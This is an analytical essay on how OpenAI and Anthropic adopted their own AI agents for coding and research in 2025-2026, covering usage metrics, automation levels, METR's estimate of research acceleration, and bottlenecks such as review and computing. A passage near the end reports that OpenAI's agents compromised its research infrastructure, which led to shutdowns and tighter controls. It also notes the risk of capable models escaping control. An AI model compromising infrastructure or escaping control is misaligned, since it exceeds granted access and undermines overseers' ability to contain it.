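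Speeding up the slow step becomes more valuable as the other steps get faster. In the example of the 100-hour feature, halving the 20 hours of deciding and checking at first raises output by only 11 percent, but it doubles output once writing code takes no time. Workers and toolmakers should therefore shift their effort to the slow step, and the ceilings some economists put on output gains may last only until they do.

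There is good evidence of this in software. Autocomplete in 2022 only helped people type code, while the agents of 2025 could write whole pull requests. At the middle stages, Demirer and colleagues found much larger gains from agents than their model predicts, which suggests that agents help with more than writing code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew by half. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, increased their pull requests by about 86 percent after adopting AI.

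The company also sped up review partly by having people do less of it. Similarly, *On Autopilot* (2026) reports that people close most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source software without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review also becomes rarer in AI developers' public code as signs of automation increase. Dropping reviews is a real gain if they caught little, but if they caught serious mistakes, the firm has only postponed the work, and the effects may take longer to appear than the 28 months that He and colleagues' data cover.

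Some slow steps lie outside the firm. A developer who can produce ten apps a month cannot give customers more time to use them. A drug company that designs molecules faster still has to follow patients for two years if side effects take that long to appear. More staff and better software do little to speed up these steps, so they are the most likely to remain bottlenecks.

In Jones and Tonetti's history of the whole economy, firms kept moving machines onto new tasks, so no particular bottleneck was permanent, but this took decades and growth did not speed up. If AI continues the pattern, they project growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project that growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, because the last bottlenecks hold it back.

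Critics think these dates are far too late. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects AI to be general enough to take over the remaining tasks sooner. It also objects that Jones assumes a fixed list of tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the disagreement largely to weak links. Jones and Tonetti's model allows a growth explosion once machines can do everything, so the dispute is mostly about how long some tasks will still need people. Past automation is a weak guide to that, because no earlier machine could do as wide a range of tasks as AI.

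## How AI labs have taken up their own agents

AI labs build these general machines and can use a new model before any customer does, so they should be among the first to show what heavy use looks like. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how their own staff use agents. The figures cover some of the measures that Chan and colleagues asked for in March, but each lab chose what to count, and almost every figure has a different denominator.

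### Tokens and hours

OpenAI's staff work with both the chatbot ChatGPT and the agent Codex, which can work on its own for minutes or hours. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026), the average employee used Codex for less than 10 percent of their tokens through August 2025. The average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex by December. Legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April 2026 and switched much faster once they began. By June, the average engineer generated 99 percent of their output tokens with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85 percent.

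Older innovations typically took 15 to 30 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual users. Among OpenAI's staff, Codex spread through most of that range in under a year. The comparison favors Codex, though, because these users all worked for the company that makes it and only had to switch from one AI tool to another.

OpenAI also reports that Codex produces 99.8 percent of the company's output tokens. This is higher than the average employee's share because heavy users count for more in a company-wide total. Suppose nine employees each generate 1,000 tokens, 850 of them with Codex, and a tenth generates a million, all with Codex. The average employee's share is 86.5 percent, but the company's share is 99.9 percent.

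Both numbers compare one AI product with another rather than measure a share of work, so an employee who gave Codex a single task all year and never opened ChatGPT would score 100 percent. Agents also use far more tokens for each request, so someone who asked ChatGPT 100 questions and gave Codex one task could use the same number of tokens with each product.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, adds up how long agents run across its research organisation and divides by the hours that people work. Until June, agents ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour days) for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may do a day's work in ten minutes or run for a day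 without producing anything usable.

The total also hides large differences between people. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At $600 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $150,000. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, and its researchers don't pay the bill, so their spending doesn't show that the agents are worth the price. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or look after infrastructure.

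Anthropic published an internal study with similar measurements on October 16. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that the combined hours of Anthropic's agents first exceeded those of its staff in March 2026, and that by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. These hours are time spent computing and using tools, according to the Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), and do not measure how much useful work the agents produced. Anthropic's agents passed its staff about three months before OpenAI's did, but the two companies may count hours or people differently, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic moved first.

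The study also measured how much human attention the agents need. Agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. In some teams, reading all the output of interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week. Staff presumably don't read it all, so some of it goes unread or another program checks it.

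Between January 2025 and June 2026, the junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, as one would expect if agents were doing the routine work that beginners used to do. But the number of technical staff kept growing, and the Russian report notes that agents arrived while the company was expanding quickly and changing its structure. Without an experiment, the study cannot separate these causes.

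### Code that Claude writes

The best-known adoption figure from any lab comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers the 80 percent conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated.

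Claude's 80 percent share of merged code is not a measure of realized automation, because it could have reached that level without anyone writing less. The company's figures show that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day now merges 800, and Claude writes 640 of them, the other 160 are still more than the old total. Engineers may well write very little by hand, however, since programs also wrote some of the lines not credited to Claude, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

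The same share can also make the productivity gain look too large. If people write a tenth of the code and keep their old speed, total output must be ten times higher. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a 2025 post that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. That guess predates the agents of 2026, but it fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that coding agents raised the number of lines far more than the number of releases. Anthropic says its eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

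Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they were probably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's pay, because the company had long put off this kind of cleanup and might never have assigned anyone to it for that long.

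Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck, much as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, now reads every proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on older code, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer adds something to their checks.

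### Epoch AI's automation levels

Counts of tokens, hours and lines do not show whether a person or a machine is in charge of the work. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposed a way to record this. It started from the O*NET database, but the 15 tasks listed there for the closest occupation, computer and information research scientists, are too broad to be much help. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems. It groups them into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

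Epoch AI also rated each task by how far current AI systems automate it, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | Work as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
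| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The ratings in the original list are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it calls "quite subjective". Both labs have since borrowed parts of the scheme.

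In September, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index based on the levels. In August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it worked at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Claude therefore worked at level 3, collaborating under close direction, on roughly two-thirds of the work.

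Anthropic based the ratings on internal records of work, including Slack messages and other documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems judge work that AI systems have done. Work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation that changes a team's plans, is also likely to be missing or underweighted.

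The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is probably partly a threshold effect. A researcher who used to split a task into five steps and check Claude's work after each one might now describe the whole task at the start and correct the result at the end. That moves the task from level 3 to level 4, but the researcher still spends time on it. If a lot of work was already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement would move much of it to level 4. Frey and Osborne's 70 percent cut-off was also sensitive to small changes near the threshold. The direction of change is credible, but the index does not measure how much of the researchers' time Claude saved.

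In an experiment that Anthropic described in June, several agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

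### Who decides and who steps in

OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent tokens into the six categories instead of the levels. In January, most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. That fraction probably understates the role of agents in planning, because choosing an experiment may take one sentence while its code may take thousands of lines. However, OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

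OpenAI's best evidence that agents replaced human work is in technical help. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also fell on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel where people answer them. A fall in requests to colleagues is stronger evidence of actual automation than a rise in token use. However, OpenAI's account of the office hours is anecdotal, and it does not say how many hours of staff time this saved.

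People also step in while agents are working. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate whether agents completed researchers' tasks and how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates, which include tasks where people helped, generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and these may be the hardest to specify or check.

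In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Frequent interventions fit that definition, since an intern also needs direction, but they would be much harder to reconcile with the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI wants to build by March 2028.

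Anthropic reports higher success rates, but it defines success differently. On the most open-ended tasks, such as finding out why a routine upgrade had crashed thousands of training jobs, 76 percent of Claude Code sessions succeeded without corrections in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions too. Staff choose which tasks to give Claude, so the rate depends on their choices as well as on the model, and Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of work can move it in the short run.

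The company also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51 percent. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion when an investigation is going badly, but these results are weak support for letting it choose the direction.

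### What staff say about themselves

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is another reason for caution.

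METR has also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The argument relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

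METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found other problems with the survey. Its title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a particular level of risk, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic messaged each of them to clarify, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

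One of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and dropped the objection only because it expected the company to correct the report. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this on its own tests and the model's months of public use. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. Anthropic could veto the review, which limits the review's independence, though METR published a critical text without redactions.

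The two surveys probably err in opposite directions, and neither can settle how much research Claude does. Employees tend to overstate how much a new tool increases their output, while those asked whether a model was dangerous had reasons to understate its abilities.

### How much faster the models improve

These figures all describe the use of agents, but labs adopt agents to build better models sooner, and until late 2026 there was little public evidence on whether agents help them do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's estimates, published in the documents released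 with its new models, were at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 times for a Haiku model.

METR published a higher estimate on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic had given it access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and to staff for interviews. To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's own index of test results. It found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). METR widens the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other sources of uncertainty.

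METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR considers the 80 percent very uncertain. There is no way to observe how fast Anthropic would have done the same research without Claude.

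The estimate is much smaller than most measures of how heavily Anthropic's staff use AI.

| Measure at Anthropic | Size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Hours of agents that staff direct, August 2026 | 6 times | Hours of the staff directing them |
| Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | About 4 times (median) | Working without AI |
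| Staff estimates of their speed, October 2026 | Up to 12 times | Informal polls on Slack |
| Progress on Anthropic's test index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The rows measure different things. Staff compared themselves with a world without AI, but METR's comparison period ended eight months after Claude Code first appeared, so its baseline already includes some help from AI. The full effect of AI on the pace of progress could therefore be larger than 1.9 times. Even so, research can speed up much less than the people doing it, partly because the supply of computing power limits it.

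METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and models may have improved more on those than on other work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the index was rising by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but if the normal rate was 13 points, it is only about 1.5 times as fast. The estimate could be too low for the coming months if agents take over more of the research.

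Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR warned that readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

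OpenAI makes a weaker claim. Its impression is that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but it does not estimate by how much. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably, and it expects overall progress to rise less than its measures of agent use.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used their models mainly as assistants. It also found that fully autonomous contributions were not yet driving progress, though it saw signs that they might soon matter more. In its review of the risk report, METR had criticised Anthropic for treating full automation as the point at which progress could accelerate dramatically. It argued that progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

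## Which causes of delay apply to AI labs

Most of the causes that delayed AT&T's switch to automatic exchanges don't apply to AI labs. Labs build the technology themselves, their staff know how to use it, and most of their work already happens on computers. Yet in August 2026 Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Either Claude could not lead the rest, or some causes of delay affect labs too.

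| Cause of delay | In most firms | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether the technology pays | Managers wait to learn from other users | Weak |
| Staff lack the skill to use it | Firms train people or hire consultants | Weak |
| Set-up and integration cost too much | Small firms cannot spread the cost | Weak to moderate |
| The best version is not yet on sale | Firms wait for the supplier | Absent |
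| People have to check the output | Checking can cost more than the labour saved | Strong |
| Computing power is scarce | Usually a small part of the cost | Strong |
| People have to decide what is worth doing | Varies by job | Strong so far |
| The system could do damage | Rules and liability limit its use | Strong, and may grow as models improve |

### Causes that labs mostly escape

A researcher at OpenAI can ask the people who built Codex about it and can often use a model before its release, whereas a farmer deciding whether to buy a tractor could learn only from neighbours who had bought one. Anthropic's data on its staff's coding sessions, for example, include a period when only insiders had access to Mythos Preview, so outside firms could not start using it until after that period.

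Set-up costs are also lower per task. A lab's few thousand employees share many internal tools, so one integration can serve a large part of the company. Labs also sell their coding agents, so customers help pay for development.

Even with these advantages, OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters switched to Codex about four months after its engineers did. Some of this delay was probably sensible, since Codex began as a coding tool and became useful for other work later, much as early tractors suited only certain crops.

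### Checking the work

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If a colleague used to take half an hour to read an engineer's 100 lines a day, reading 800 with the same care would take four hours, half a working day. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes* reports that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports the same, but both articles rely on Anthropic's June essay, so they are not independent evidence.

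Engineers could not have merged so much code if review strictly limited their work, as METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues about the eightfold figure in a LessWrong post. If every line needed a fixed amount of other work, such as review, and that work had taken half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could only have doubled the number of lines. So unless engineers used to spend almost all their time writing code, they must now be doing less other work per line. They may be reviewing less closely, or writing less important code that needs less thought.

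Anthropic's automated reviewer now does part of the company's code review. In a test, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Because human reviewers had missed those bugs, the test shows what the tool adds to human review, but not what would happen if it replaced people. It could still overlook many bugs that people catch.

How much checking a lab can afford depends on how often its agents succeed. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, H the hours a person would need to do the task, and c the hours spent checking each attempt. A finished task takes 1/p attempts on average, so checking takes c/p hours, and delegation saves time only if

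c < p × H

In a November 18 follow-up to its September report, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours 13 percent of the time in March and 35 percent in October. For a six-hour task, the longest check that still saves time therefore rose from about 47 minutes to just over two hours. This calculation assumes that people check failed attempts as carefully as successful ones, and that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. If people can spot failures at a glance, longer checks on the other attempts would still save time.

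The limit varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

Some output also needs close reading because its faults are hard to see. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that some researchers described agents' work as "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. A mistake that would waste an afternoon in a small script can waste weeks of computing if it reaches a large training run.

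### What agents cost next to a researcher

Until recently, labs could treat the running cost of agents as minor. In August the median OpenAI researcher's agent use cost about $150,000 a year at list prices. By October it cost $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile it cost $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year.

The average must be higher than the median. If a tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day and another 40 percent use at least $2,400, the average is at least $3,260 a day, or about $815,000 a year.

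Labs rarely disclose what a typical researcher earns. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, mentions packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but those go to the most sought-after people. Suppose a typical researcher costs $1 million a year in salary, shares and overheads, and the work is worth what it costs. Agents that cost $600,000 a year then pay for themselves only if they raise the value of that work by more than 60 percent.

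The cost to OpenAI may be much lower than the list price. If running the agents costs a third of the list price, a gain of 20 percent is enough. But a lab short of chips could have sold the same computing to customers, so the list price is a reasonable measure of what it gave up. Ball also argues that labs are short of talent, so the alternative to an agent may be no researcher rather than a cheaper one.

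OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer among the 101 respondents was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

These answers imply a rough ceiling on how much the agents raise output. A team that would give up at most 30 percent of its computing to keep frontier agents gets as much done with them and 70 percent of its computing as it would with all of its computing and no frontier agents. If output rises at most in proportion to computing, the agents multiply output by no more than 1/0.7, or 1.43. The headcount answer gives a looser ceiling of 1/0.6, or 1.67.

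Both are far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves in March. Researchers might have assumed they could fall back on older agents, in which case the ceiling would limit only the newest agents' advantage over those. The ceiling would also be too low if important experiments need some minimum number of chips. The question was also hypothetical. Still, researchers gave a much more modest answer when they had to compare agents with something they value than when they estimated their own speed.

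In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The comparison excluded the cost of using the newest model, which for a heavy user can exceed an engineer's pay.

### Computing power and research judgement

People who design experiments faster want to run more of them, and each experiment needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

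Agents also use chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July statement by OpenAI that the share of research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. Agents hardly affected anyone's experiments then, but a team that now runs many agents may have to choose between agents and experiments.

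How much limited computing delays AI labs depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. An agent might find a test that uses less computing, or predict that an experiment will fail. Cunningham and colleagues note that the one attempt to estimate this tradeoff was inconclusive. The OpenAI survey is weak evidence that computing is scarcer than researchers, because the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's people but only 30 percent of its computing. OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

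According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is the best-informed opinion available, since METR had internal data on computing and training, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

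Even if computing power is plentiful, someone has to decide who gets it. Ball describes a researcher with a new idea who spends months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to provide the chips. He expects this bargaining to be much harder to automate than coding, because it means settling disagreements about strategy.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with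 all the ideas they named.

Judgement may matter less than this suggests. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs in AI are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5 percent, and only that part gets no faster, research could go at most 20 times faster under Amdahl's law. Progress at Anthropic is only about twice as fast as before, so either judgement takes up much more than 5 percent of the work, or something else, such as checking results or computing power, is the limit for now.

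### OpenAI cuts back its own use

In summer 2026 OpenAI restricted its most capable system after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident also involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service that provides its isolated training environments, and later restored it with strict limits.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, depended on that service. The computing used for this training fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. OpenAI also paused it for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of the computing used in Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safeguards.

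On August 7 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have cyber capabilities at the critical level, the highest risk level in its safety policy, and required staff to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent, while computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of that drop.

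These percentages imply that, of every 100 units of computing beforehand, Astra had about 25 and lost 15, while the other models had about 75 and gained 13. The total fell by only about 2 units, so researchers quickly found other uses for the chips.

This is an unusually clear case of delay unrelated to feasibility. Astra could do as much on August 8 as on August 6, and researchers presumably still wanted to use it. The near-constant total does not show that research continued at the same speed. The figures cover computing for training experiments, not how much staff used agents in their daily work, and a chip running an older model may contribute less to progress than one running Astra.

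Security also differs from the other causes of delay because better models can increase the delay it causes. Although a more reliable agent needs less checking, a more capable one can do more damage if it escapes control. OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra because of the model's capabilities. Safety work also takes staff time. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77 percent between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved from other projects.

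Labs may also choose to go slower. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But a lab has little reason to slow down if its rivals do not.

### Who expects a lag

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology's effects arrive only as fast as people, firms and institutions adapt, and that this takes decades across most of the economy. Their argument is mainly about the wider economy and should apply least to AI labs. But OpenAI's summer restrictions illustrate their point that people limit a system's use when its mistakes could be serious.

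*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the other extreme. In it, a leading lab puts each new agent to work on the lab's research almost as soon as the agent exists, and research speeds up with every generation. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate for Anthropic several months ahead of that timeline. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's index and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd's extrapolation treats the rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months as a trend, but part of the rise may have come from tasks crossing a threshold at the same time.

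Ball expects labs to automate quickly but is unsure what that will achieve. He imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of them looking for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 exploring new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put such efficiency gains at about 400 percent a year. Ball considers what agents might do to that rate:

| Effect of automated researchers | Efficiency gain per year |
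|---|---|
| Gains grow in proportion to a tenfold workforce | 4,000% |
| The rate doubles | 800% |
| The rate rises by a fifth | 480% |

Ball thinks the top row is unlikely, because human researchers may already have found most of the practical gains. He and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree less about how soon labs will use agents than about how much remains for agents to find.

AI researchers have mostly expected automation to spread unevenly across their work. The eight whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 expected automation over the next few years to come mainly from engineering tasks, but disagreed about how far it would go. Those whom Field and colleagues interviewed later expected a gradual move from assistants to autonomous systems.

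So far, the record supports the forecasters on how quickly labs would start using agents, and the researchers on the order in which labs would hand over tasks. Labs handed over coding and monitoring first, and people still do most of the planning. How quickly people will hand over the rest of the work remains disputed.

### Automatability does not imply automation

Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. This definition covers technical feasibility and cost but not adoption, though the debate often conflates these questions. Labs could still employ people after AI research becomes automatable, because of slow diffusion or regulation.

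They add that progress may not keep speeding up even with full automation, because new ideas may become harder to find or research may run short of something AI cannot supply, such as chips. Progress can also speed up without full automation, since an AI assistant can speed up research that people still direct.

Their main question is whether AI could sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or computing. They trace a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The loop sustains itself if

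return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They estimate the first term at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so steady progress has needed effort to grow as fast as efficiency. They put the last term at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To keep the loop going without more people or chips, those seven points must roughly triple research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

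To estimate the actual gain, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Over about the same period, by their reading, the boost engineers got from AI rose from roughly nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. That works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, seven points raise research effort only about 1.8 times, so the rest has to come from people and chips.

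Nine percent per point is below 15 percent, but both numbers could easily be wrong. The 9 percent combines a fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview with a 16-point figure for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also think that staff overestimated their gain, and that research effort rises less than staff productivity because people are only one input. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and other inputs can partly replace it, a fourfold gain for staff multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

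Other choices change the result in the opposite direction. The 15 percent threshold is based on an estimate, for pretraining only, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times a year for all stages of training. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough.

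The gain per point has probably also grown, since better agents change research more than early ones did. If so, an average since early 2025 understates the current figure. In a METR note, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The comparison of 9 with 15 is therefore mainly useful for showing which measurements would settle the matter.

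AI can considerably raise the pace of Anthropic's progress while the company still depends on more chips and people to keep that pace rising. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But the simulation assumes how fast labs and other firms hand over tasks, which is the point in dispute.

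### The productivity paradox inside a lab

The four explanations for weak productivity growth can also apply to a lab whose models improve less than expected given how much work its agents do.

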